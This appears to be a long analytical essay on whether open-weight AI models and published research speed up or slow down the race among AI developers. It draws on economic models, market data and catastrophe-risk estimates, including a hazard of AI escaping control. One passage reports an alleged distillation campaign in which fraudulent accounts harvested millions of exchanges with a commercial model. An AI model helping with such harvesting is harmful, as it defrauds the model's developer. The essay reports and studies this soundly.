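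One reply to Taylor describes a lab that cares about more than profit and would prefer not to advance AI as fast as it can. The lab needs 300 per customer to stay in business, and the upgrade costs 500. While the free model stays at 4, the lab earns 600 without upgrading, so it can stay in business without the upgrade. If the free model is going to reach 7, the lab would earn only 200 without the upgrade, so it trains the upgrade and earns 400 after costs. The free model therefore pushes a reluctant lab into the race even though the gain from upgrading has fallen.

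### Rivals, borrowed methods and confident founders

Taylor assumed a single closed seller but acknowledged that the real market has several. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measured market concentration by adding up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. The score fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, about what five equal sellers would produce. Taylor argued that each company may still have a monopoly on what its model does best, such as programming. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this, reporting that no single model dominates across all uses.

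When closed models compete directly, a free model that trails them may not reduce the profit from racing. If two companies both sell models worth 6 a day to customers, each undercuts the other until neither earns much. The first to upgrade its model to 9 can then charge 3 a day, because its customers' next-best choice is the rival's model, worth 6. It can charge this much whether the free model is worth 4 or 5.

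Taylor pointed out that the model also leaves out what developers learn from a free model. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found that researchers working on language models became significantly more active after Meta released its LLaMA model. Suppose these lessons cut the cost of the upgrade in the table from 950 per customer to 800. As long as the free model stays below 6, the gain is 900, so the lessons turn a loss into a profit. If the free model will reach 7, the gain is only 700 and the upgrade still isn't worth training. Free models can therefore speed up established companies while trailing them and slow them down after catching up.

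Another objection is that people who found AI companies tend to be unusually sure of success. A founder who expects an upgrade to be worth 11 a day, when it will actually be worth 9, will predict a gain of 1,300 even if the free model is going to reach 7. The founder then pays 800 to train it and gains only 700. Enough such losses would eventually slow training down, but until then the fear of falling behind would speed it up. Developers of free models may also race one another, since the prestige of having the best one disappears when somebody releases a better one.

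### What customers pay for

Customers have kept paying for closed models after free ones matched them, though Taylor's pricing rule implies that a closed model then earns nothing. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. On average, closed models handled 80% of the tokens (the word-sized pieces of text that models read and write) and took over 95% of the revenue, at about six times the price of open ones. Yet open models typically matched the best closed ones on standard tests within three to six months.

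Some customers paid for closed models when an open one was cheaper and better on those tests. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching would have saved such customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. The figure is rough because they extrapolated it from a marketplace with just under 1% of the trade.

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, offers the explanation that customers buy a service, which includes software tools, fast servers and a company they can hold to a contract. Publishing a model's weights gives away none of these. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and within days had to stop taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough servers for them all.

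This weakens the calming effect that Taylor found. Suppose the closed company's service is worth an extra 2 a day. When the free model reaches 7, the company's old model earns 1 a day instead of nothing, and the upgrade earns 4. The difference is 3 a day, as it was before the free model improved, so the gain from upgrading returns to 900.

The protection is not permanent. According to Taboga, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 but only 23% in July. Their traffic still grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, but the whole market grew even faster. Tech Brew's *Maybe you don’t need the brand name AI* reported that OpenAI was considering large price cuts and that Anthropic kept postponing a costlier pricing scheme for its Fable 5 model.

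Free models seem to hurt sellers most at the cheap end of the market. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, reports that closed models capture high-value tasks while open ones handle large volumes of cheaper work. Du found that prices of the cheapest models halved about every 1.1 years, whereas flagship prices did not fall steadily. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Du defined a flagship as a model costing more than $5 per million input tokens, so any flagship that became cheap left the category. Even so, a company has a strong reason to keep producing new models if last year's soon has to compete with free ones and this year's doesn't. In the table, when a free model reaches 7, a company that stands still loses two-thirds of its revenue, while one that upgrades loses only 40%.

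### How investors react to open releases

If investors thought free models made racing less profitable, they would sell shares in the companies that race and in their suppliers. They did so in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning at less than a twentieth of the price. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost 17% of its value in one trading day. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) put the loss at more than $500 billion by midday.

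Companies that use AI did better. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, a preliminary draft by Zhao (2025), compares American firms that discussed generative AI on calls with investors in 2023 and 2024 with firms that didn't. Between R1's release and 28 January, after allowing for general market movements, the firms that had discussed it gained 1.2% relative to those that hadn't. This came to about $200 billion across 733 firms. Providers of AI models and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6%. Zhao found no such gain in the days before the release, or when firms were sorted by how often they mentioned tariffs instead. The result fits Taylor's claim that a better free model moves value from sellers to customers.

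The sellers won't necessarily slow down. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so spending on the race continued to grow despite the sell-off. Taboga attributes this growth partly to cheaper AI encouraging people to use more of it, but better models and new uses probably did more. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut raises use by only slightly more than 10% in the short run, which would leave total spending about the same.

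Investors reacted differently to Kimi K3, which was close to the best closed models but not much cheaper. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6% between 15 and 17 July 2026, while those of the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35.1% and 17.1%. These two labs had sold some of the best open-weight models and had few other businesses. Taboga concludes that investors took R1 to mean that AI needed fewer chips, and Kimi K3 to mean that there was one more competitor. The figures are raw price changes, and the July ones cover days when investors were also repricing chip shares and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again.

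Share prices also provide indirect evidence that investors associate profits with the frontier. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in AI use. The top fifth of companies outperformed the bottom fifth by 0.52% a week when they measured use of closed models, and by 0.23% when they measured use of open-weight models. The most exposed companies also did 1.7% better than the least exposed over the five days around releases by frontier developers, while other releases had a weaker effect. However, most of these companies don't build AI, and the data cover only January 2024 to April 2026, a boom that may not last.

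*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) tracked US government bond yields from 15 trading days before each of 47 model releases to 15 days after. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around the 24 closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around the 23 open ones. Differences in the models' performance, distance from the frontier or country of origin didn't explain the split.

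One possible reason is that free models lead many more firms to borrow and build AI systems. Another is that investors think open releases make either enormous growth or human extinction more likely, and both prospects give people less reason to save. Björkegren can't tell these explanations apart, and some of his checks couldn't distinguish the rise around open releases from the existing trend. The difference between open and closed releases was more robust. His results for technology shares were too noisy to show whether open releases hurt the companies in the race.

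### Why a government might race anyway

The computer scientist Wei Dai accepted that open models probably weaken the profit motive for racing, but argued that they can strengthen governments' desire to race for security and power. Governments may seek a decisive lead even if it earns them no money. A government that seems hopelessly behind has little reason to join such a race, and may look for other ways to protect itself. If someone then releases a strong open model, that government's researchers can study it and nearly catch up, and the government may decide to spend far more on AI.

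Suppose a country wins the race once its AI is 5 points more capable than its rival's, and one country's AI is at 9 while the other's is at 3. The front-runner has already won. A free model at 7 would lift the other country to 7 and cut the lead to 2, so neither country would dominate, which is what supporters of wide access want. But the front-runner could now win by reaching 12 and its rival by reaching 14, so both have a reason to race that neither had before.

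Lost revenue would do little to discourage governments from racing. Chinese central and local governments already support AI companies with investment funds, public computing centres and vouchers for computing power, though Taboga warns against assuming that any particular low price results from a subsidy. Dai's objection seems strongest for a country that has money, chips and researchers but lacks the latest methods. A country that mainly wants AI for its hospitals and offices might instead use the free model and spend less on developing its own. Nobody has measured which response is more common.

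### Who gives models away

The effect of free models on a race depends on who releases them. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) assumes that each developer wants to be as far ahead of its best rival as possible, or as little behind it as possible. A developer that opens its work benefits from outsiders' corrections, improvements and goodwill, but its rivals can use the work too. It publishes if it gains more from outsiders' help than its best rival gains from the release.

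Suppose three developers have capability levels of 10, 9 and 5. If the leader publishes, it gains 1 from the community, but the runner-up gains 2 and draws level, so the leader keeps its work closed. If the laggard publishes, it gains 1, while the leader, which has little to learn from it, gains only 0.3. This narrows the gap between them from 5 to 4.3, so the laggard publishes. For this reason, Mladenovic and colleagues expect developers that are behind, rather than leaders, to open their work.

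A laggard also has no reason to care how its release affects the race between the leader and the runner-up. If the laggard's work raises the runner-up from 9 to 9.9 and the leader from 10 to 10.3, the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone can see the size of the lead, the leader takes precautions in proportion to it, so this release could cut the leader's precautions by more than half.

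Mladenovic and colleagues don't count this as a harm, because they measure social welfare by total scientific progress, not by safety. If the leader published too, welfare by that measure would rise by 3. Publishing would also eliminate the leader's advantage over the runner-up.

Companies' behaviour broadly fits the prediction. Habibi found that a model scoring 10 points higher than the best open model on a 100-point test was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Large technology companies were more likely than other businesses to open their models. Habibi's explanation is that they sell other products, so they can give a model away, let outsiders improve it and profit from better products. A small firm needs the income from its model, and a firm that owned nearly every product using AI would gain little from outside help.

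That reasoning also implies that when good free models exist, only larger firms will find it worthwhile to train new ones. Free models might therefore reduce the number of developers at the frontier, which lowers the danger in most formal models of racing. But they might also bring the remaining developers closer together in capability, which raises the danger.

Governments can change these incentives. The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties, which makes it cheaper to release a model openly. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) find that the effect of such rules depends on how good a model already is, because developers of stronger models earn more by keeping them closed.

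Forcing a developer to be open can backfire even as economic policy. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, consider a developer that sells its model to a company that adapts it for the public. The developer may keep its fee low at first, because a customer that gains experience with one model is less likely to switch to another. If the law makes the developer publish everything that would help the customer adapt a rival's model, the developer may expect to lose the customer anyway and raise its fee before that happens. The customer may then do less with the model than under partial secrecy. This is less likely if the customer's experience would be just as useful with a rival's model, because the developer then gains less from a low fee.

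## What would happen if every finding were published at once

Free models that trail the frontier leave much of the reward for being ahead in place. If every developer published everything it learned about making AI more capable, as soon as it learned it, nobody could get ahead. The economist Li Gan analyses that case in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and reaches the strongest formal conclusion in favour of openness: labs would slow down as much as they would under a common rule, meaning a limit on speed or a duty of safety that binds every developer at once.

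### The danger, the prize and the value of a month

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do.

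The hazard is the chance per month that AI causes a catastrophe or escapes control, given that this hasn't happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, a probability of about 11%. Some of the hazard comes from using powerful models and builds up over time. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet, and builds up with each gain in capability. Safety research lowers both. In the baseline, a year of it cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been.

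Delaying stronger models by a month therefore means another month of exposure to the models already in use, but also more safety research before the stronger ones arrive. The value of a month is how much total hazard falls, on net, if they arrive one month later. If total hazard is 0.50 and the value of a month is 0.02, waiting a month lowers total hazard to 0.48 and the chance of catastrophe from 39.3% to 38.1%. In the baseline, the value of a month is highest when labs are going fast, so each further month of delay is worth less than the one before. If safety research achieved nothing, the value would be negative, and no lab would have a reason to slow down.

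The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth three times what each lab would have without it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by about 1.08, so arriving early helps but doesn't settle who wins. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all three labs with nothing.

### Where a racing lab stops

Suppose the three labs are level, and one of them considers speeding up enough to arrive a month earlier.

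- It gets its money sooner. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, this is worth 0.25% of its expected payoff.
- Its chance of winning the prize rises from 33.3% to 35.0%. If the lab is worth 1 without the prize and the prize is worth 3, its expected payoff rises from 2 to 2.05, or by 2.5%.
- Total hazard rises, but only one lab in three has sped up, so it rises by a third of the value of a month.

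The lab keeps speeding up until a third of the value of a month equals 2.75%, so the value of a month is about 8.3%. Gan calls this figure the lab's hurdle, because the lab will accept a month of delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least that much.

For *N* labs, the gain from arriving a month earlier is *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, and the loss is the value of a month divided by *N*. Multiplying both by *N* shows that the loss outweighs the gain only if the value of a month exceeds a hurdle of *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. Here *r* is the discount rate, κ is the strength of the contest (0.075 a month), and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain (one half in the baseline).

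With three labs, the hurdle has three parts: 0.25% from discounting, 7.5% from the contest for the prize, and 0.50% from the hazard externality. The hazard externality is the danger that a developer's speed creates for others, which the developer therefore ignores.

If a common rule makes all three labs arrive a month later, the hazard falls by the full value of a month, and one of the labs still wins the prize. Discounting is then the only reason to hurry, so the hurdle falls to 0.25%. The table gives the results, including one figure (37 months) calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

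| | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard from its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds them | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

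The contest's share of the improvement depends on whether it is removed first or second. Removing it first lowers the danger from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total improvement from moving to the common rule. If the labs first start counting all the hazard they create, the danger falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. The shares differ because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as though every gain from speed, including better odds of the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the improvement.

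The research shares are so low because computing power keeps growing. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only about four months. The takeoff period lasts 69 months only if labs almost stop research and wait for their computing power to grow nearly 3,000-fold. It is hard to picture a company doing this, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

### One lab's restraint

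If one lab alone cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. With milder restraint, one lab acting alone achieves only a slightly larger share of the reduction. If it cuts to 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%, compared with 52% under a rule holding all three labs at 10%.

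UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a more hopeful result from the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously. In Gan's model, a small cut by one of three labs slows its rivals only if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab would have without it. The baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so rivals ignore small cuts and respond only to large ones.

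Requiring more safety work also reduces the danger less than it might seem. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research from 50% to 75%, and the danger would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety share would lower it to 4%. Gan therefore doesn't expect the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, to slow the race.

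### Why publishing everything slows the labs

If every lab published its capability findings at once, all three would work from the same knowledge. A lab that did more research would advance its rivals as much as itself, so each lab would keep a one-in-three chance of the prize, and the 7.5% from the contest would disappear.

Publishing every finding at once also removes the hazard externality. When labs work separately, a lab that arrives a month earlier adds a third of a month's value to the danger and keeps the benefit of the extra month. When they share everything, research that brings one lab forward by a month brings all three forward, so the danger rises by a full month's value. The lab gains only the 0.25% from discounting. It therefore stops at the same hurdle as under a common rule, even though it cares no more about its rivals than before.

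Labs might also slow down for a reason the model leaves out. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, points out that a company doing capability research in public pays for all the computing power but shares the benefit with its competitors.

This result seems to contradict the older racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which making the teams more equal makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in the older model can still pull ahead by cutting safety, even if they all know the same things, whereas Gan's model fixes each lab's safety effort. If labs shared every finding but could still release an AI model sooner by testing it less, some of the contest would probably return.

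### Late publication

Delaying publication gives a lab a head start for as long as the delay lasts. The table shows how much a head start is worth in the baseline, where all three labs compete for the prize.

| Head start over two level rivals | Odds against each rival multiply by | Chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 33% |
| 3 months | 1.25 | 38% |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 44% |
| 12 months | 2.5 | 55% |

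Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. A lab with a head start that long would have a 40% chance of winning the prize. But that gap is between different developers' models, and doesn't measure how long a lab would wait before publishing its own findings.

Gan does not calculate how much of the race a given publication delay would bring back, but it probably depends on when the delay occurs. At full speed, labs take about 15 months to make the first half of the takeoff period's capability gains, and only three more to make the rest. If the leader published everything three months late, its rivals would have read only the findings behind the first half when it finished. A delay that does little harm today could therefore restore much of the race near the end, when most of the danger arises.

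### Research kept private

Labs also have a strong reason to withhold findings, especially when everyone else is publishing. At the slow pace of a common rule, the value of a month is only 0.25%. A lab that secretly kept enough research to arrive a month ahead would gain about 2.75% and raise the hazard by about 0.08%. The gain would be 33 times the added hazard, so a voluntary promise to publish would be unlikely to last.

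Labs are currently moving away from full publication. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the most capable systems are the least transparent, and developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a researcher at the evaluator METR, argues that near-total publication would at least make it easy for outsiders, including researchers at rival companies, to check whether a lab was breaking rules. METR currently has to send companies a list of questions, each with an obvious link to the risk it is studying. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of unlocked doors. But the essay accepts that total transparency would mean forcing the world's most powerful companies to destroy extremely valuable intellectual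 property, and it expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

### Partial openness and new entrants

In the baseline, each lab races harder when there are more labs, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and takes a smaller share of the hazard into account. Two racing labs spend 11% of their computing power on research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four spend 95%, the most the model allows, with an 81% chance.

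Partial openness could therefore make matters worse if it helped newcomers enter without removing the leaders' head starts. This is an inference, because Gan models only private research and complete publication. The table uses the formula to calculate the hurdle for different numbers of labs, and its middle column shows a hypothetical case in which partial openness halves the value of a head start.

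| Labs | Head start as valuable as in the baseline | Half as valuable | Every finding published at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 2.75% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 5.8% | 0.25% |
| 7 | 15.3% | 8.5% | 0.25% |

If openness halves the value of a head start and adds one lab to the existing three, the hurdle falls from 8.3% to 5.8%, and the danger ends up between 53% and 75%. If it adds four labs instead, the hurdle rises to 8.5%, so the extra competitors cancel the improvement. If it adds one lab but leaves head starts as valuable as before, the danger rises from 75% to 81%.

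These figures assume that a newcomer has as much computing power as everyone else, which would be unusual. They also assume that adding a lab doesn't raise the total danger unless the labs speed up. If each lab instead adds its own danger, having more labs doesn't necessarily make each one race harder, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

### Rivals abroad

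Anyone can read a published finding, including labs that publish nothing in return. The model of domestic labs leaves this out, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the whole takeoff period is set to 1, the follower starts about 0.058 behind. Each month it absorbs 10.6% of the gap from the leader's work, initially about 0.0062, and adds about 0.0014 through its own research. About 81% of its early progress therefore comes from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in 12 months.

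The 81% is calculated from the AI Futures Project's assumptions about the lag and the catch-up time, not measured. The group puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms.

Publishing everything would presumably help the follower absorb more. If it absorbed the gap twice as fast, then by Gan's equation it would catch a leader that had stopped in about nine months. But the coordinated pace takes 51 months longer than racing. Labs in one country that slowed to that pace would fall behind a foreign rival that read all their work and kept racing. If they could delay by at most a year, the best common pace would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe, and that figure counts only the danger from labs under the rule. In Gan's calculations,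 some rules that make the leader safer increase the danger for the world, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff period and let a racing follower catch up when capability is high.

The AI Futures Project concludes that publishing all American research is less attractive as a unilateral policy than as part of an international deal, though it says this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway. If foreign labs published everything too, they would join the shared frontier, and the hurdle would stay at 0.25% however many joined. But this assumes that foreign labs want the same things as Gan's labs. A government that valued a military lead more than any commercial prize would have a reason to keep research secret.

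### How much depends on the 75%

The 75% chance of catastrophe is an input to the model. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" along with the 18-month takeoff period and the three companies. Gan also tries 25%, a figure that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave for AI takeover by 2100. With that input, the chance of catastrophe is 25% under racing and 3.8% under a common rule. The racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and the contest's average share of the improvement falls from 65% to 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause of the improvement.

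The strength of the contest also depends on the assumed danger. Gan supposes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so. If the assumed danger is 75%, a year's head start must multiply a lab's odds by 2.5. If it is 25%, the multiple is only about 1.1. The market is the same in both cases, so the 7.5% is not evidence of how fiercely AI companies compete.

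Labs will also act on their own estimate of the danger, which may be much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed danger were 10%, the value of a month at the racing pace would be 0.63%. That is below the 0.75% from discounting and the hazard externality, so labs would race at least that fast even without a prize. Publication would still slow them, because 0.63% is above the 0.25% hurdle. But if they put the danger below about 4%, even instant publication would not persuade them to use less than half their computing power for research.

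### What the model leaves out

The labs in Gan's model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. In reality, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs earn money as their AI improves, which gives them a reason to hurry even if they all advance together. If arriving a month earlier brought each of Gan's labs extra earnings worth 1% of its payoff, the hurdle under full publication would rise from 0.25% to 1.25%, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 6% to between 12% and 33%. The effect could be smaller, since labs with identical AI systems would compete away much of the extra revenue.

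The model also leaves out what customers gain from better AI. A common rule would give them more computing power but make them wait more than four extra years for the most capable systems, which might cure diseases or make goods much cheaper. Nor does the model count the losses a catastrophe would impose on everyone outside the labs. The 69-month pace is therefore the best for the labs, but the best pace for society could be faster or slower.

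The model also leaves out misuse of the published findings by terrorists or hostile states, because the only danger it includes is AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. At present, attackers who rely on open-weight models have to wait for capabilities that closed models already have. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight models six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. Publishing every finding at once would shorten that wait and give defenders less time to prepare, although attackers would still need the computing power to turn a finding into a working model unless labs released the weights too.

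## Whether openness speeds AI up, and what speed does to a lead

Gan concludes that labs would slow down if they published everything, but many people expect openness to make AI advance faster. Either could be right, because publishing research makes it more useful to the world and less profitable to its inventor. The pace matters because it determines how long people have to prepare for advanced AI and changes how much power a lead of a few months gives its holder.

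### How openness could speed research up or slow it down

Any number of labs can use an idea at once, so publishing it lets more people build on it without rediscovering it. Suppose two secretive labs each make the same ten discoveries a year. If they divided the work and shared their results, both could have twenty. Publication also helps a lab recruit, since researchers, especially the most talented young ones, want to build a reputation. But recruitment probably has more effect on which lab gets ahead than on how fast the whole field advances, unless the freedom to publish attracts people from other fields.

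Openness can also slow research, because companies invest in research partly to profit from knowing things that others don't. In the example, if sharing led the two labs to cut their research by more than half, each would end up with fewer than the ten discoveries it had alone. With five labs, the cut would have to exceed four-fifths. The true thresholds are a little lower, because some of a secretive lab's discoveries leak out anyway.

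Bostrom gives several reasons why companies would keep investing in research even if they had to publish it. Doing research trains their staff to understand other people's. Copying takes time, so an inventor still gets a head start. The inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. A mining company that finds a better way to extract ore can profit from its own deposits even if every rival copies the method. Similarly, a company that rents out computers for AI gains customers when a published technique makes AI more useful.

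How openness affects the speed of AI progress depends largely on whether one lab opens up or a rule makes every lab do so. Bostrom thinks progress would probably speed up if one lab published voluntarily, because the others would get its findings and keep their reasons to invest. A rule requiring every lab to publish would weaken the reward for investing, and he sees no general answer about its overall effect. In Gan's model, full publication works like such a rule, and the weaker reward slows the labs down.

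Even one inventor who gives inventions away could slow progress in the long run. Saint-Paul (2002), in *Growth Effects of non Proprietary Innovation*, models an economy in which philanthropists give away inventions while companies sell theirs. Suppose companies make ten inventions a year and a philanthropist adds two. The total rises to twelve at first. But if the free products reduce profits so much that companies later make only seven inventions a year, the total falls to nine. This slowdown doesn't always occur in the model, and it is more likely if the philanthropist's work duplicates products that companies already sell.

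Bostrom draws on this model and concludes that open research is most likely to speed progress when it concerns theory or methods and doesn't compete directly with a commercial product. By that reasoning, a paper on a better training method should speed AI up more reliably than a free AI model that takes customers from the companies paying for research.

### How quickly techniques already spread

The effect of publication also depends on how fast ideas would spread without it and how much those ideas contribute to progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of each model's performance came from computing power, techniques shared across the field, and techniques specific to its developer.

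Between Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start of this period, and GPT-4.5, the best at the end, scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning rose from 30% to 85%. Improvements in shared techniques cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, but the computing power used to train the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold. On the logarithmic scale that Mertens and colleagues use, computing power contributed 2.9 to the rise in scores, shared techniques 0.7, and differences between the two developers 0.3. The remaining contribution was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

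So even if publication had caused all the shared progress, it would explain only a small part of the advance at the frontier. Publication probably matters more to developers that are catching up. Among major developers, the computing power needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and shared and private techniques contributed about equally to that fall. These results exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also rely on outside estimates of the computing power that went into some closed models.

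Rivals can copy quickly even when a developer reveals little. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, sometimes using several times less computing power for training. Merely knowing that something works can persuade a rival to try it. But the rival still has to run experiments and then train a model, which might take three months, while the leader keeps advancing. The leader can also copy from whatever its followers publish.

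Ideas also travel with researchers who change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that important insights rarely stay within one institution or country, because a confidentiality agreement can't stop people from using the general know-how they have gained. Employers can delay this by restricting where researchers go next, and Google DeepMind reportedly bars some of them from joining a rival for six to twelve months (Fortune, 2025). These restrictions don't seem to have stopped researchers from leaving, since Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind has been losing ground in the competition for researchers while OpenAI and Anthropic gain.

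Job moves may bring knowledge mainly to the leading firms while still letting new firms join the leaders, so they don't necessarily make developers more equal. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used employment records to trace AI workers' moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of firms that hired the most took in 73% of the workers who moved in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. Yet about 27% of the US firms most central to this network lost that position each year, compared with under 10% in networks of other workers. The data cover banks and carmakers as well as AI labs, and end in 2022, so they are only a rough guide to frontier AI developers.

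The fastest route is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

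Epoch AI estimates from patchy evidence that distillation lets a follower use several times less computing power. That would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not eliminate it. Small models also gain less from distillation. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80% on a mathematics competition. Among models trained on its outputs, one of nearly the same active size scored 73% and a much smaller one scored 29%. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that several other factors were at least as important as distillation to the speed of Chinese labs, including the labs' own inventions and other kinds of leaks.

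A closed lab that sells access to its model is therefore already helping its rivals catch up. Publishing its methods would help them more, but would probably save them months rather than years as long as these other routes stay open. This fits Bostrom's expectation that a little more openness would have only a modest effect on the pace of AI.

### Whether faster progress is worse

The main drawback of faster AI progress is that it leaves less time to make AI safe. Openness could make this worse by helping other AI research more than it helps safety research, which Bostrom expects to be fairly open in any case. Suppose advanced AI is ten years away and the safety work will take nine. If openness makes AI research 20% faster and safety research only 5% faster, AI arrives after 8.3 years, before the safety work is finished at 8.6. Governments would also have less time to set up institutions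 and reach agreements.

Faster AI progress also has benefits. Bostrom's examples include better medicine and self-driving vehicles, which could prevent many of the estimated 1.2 million road deaths a year. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might also reduce the danger to civilisation from nuclear war or engineered diseases if it arrives before they occur.

Whether these benefits outweigh the costs depends largely on whose lives count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the probability that it kills everyone is *x*, launching it now gives each person an expected 1,400(1 − *x*) years, which is more than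 40 as long as *x* is below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching, whereas openness mainly affects the date. In the same model, people have a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before the launch. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If the launch is delayed by a year, 2.5% of people die before it and lose an 80% chance of a very long life, which lowers the average person's chance of one by 2 percentage points. The extra year of ordinary life before the launch makes up for a little of this loss, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1.9 points.

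A steady death rate of 2.5% a year gives people an average of 40 more years to live, but it exaggerates how many will die soon, because most people with decades left die towards the end of them. The world's 170,000 deaths a day come to only about 0.75% of its population a year. At that rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the danger by about half a percentage point.

Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live has much less reason to hurry, because a year is a tiny part of the whole future. For them, the main risk of waiting is that something else destroys civilisation first. The last row of the table is based on the assumptions that this has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and that superintelligence would remove the danger.

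| Whose lives count | Fall in AI risk that justifies a year's delay, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
| People now alive, dying at 2.5% a year | 1.9 points |
| People now alive, dying at about today's rate | 0.5 points |
| Everyone who might ever live | 0.08 points |

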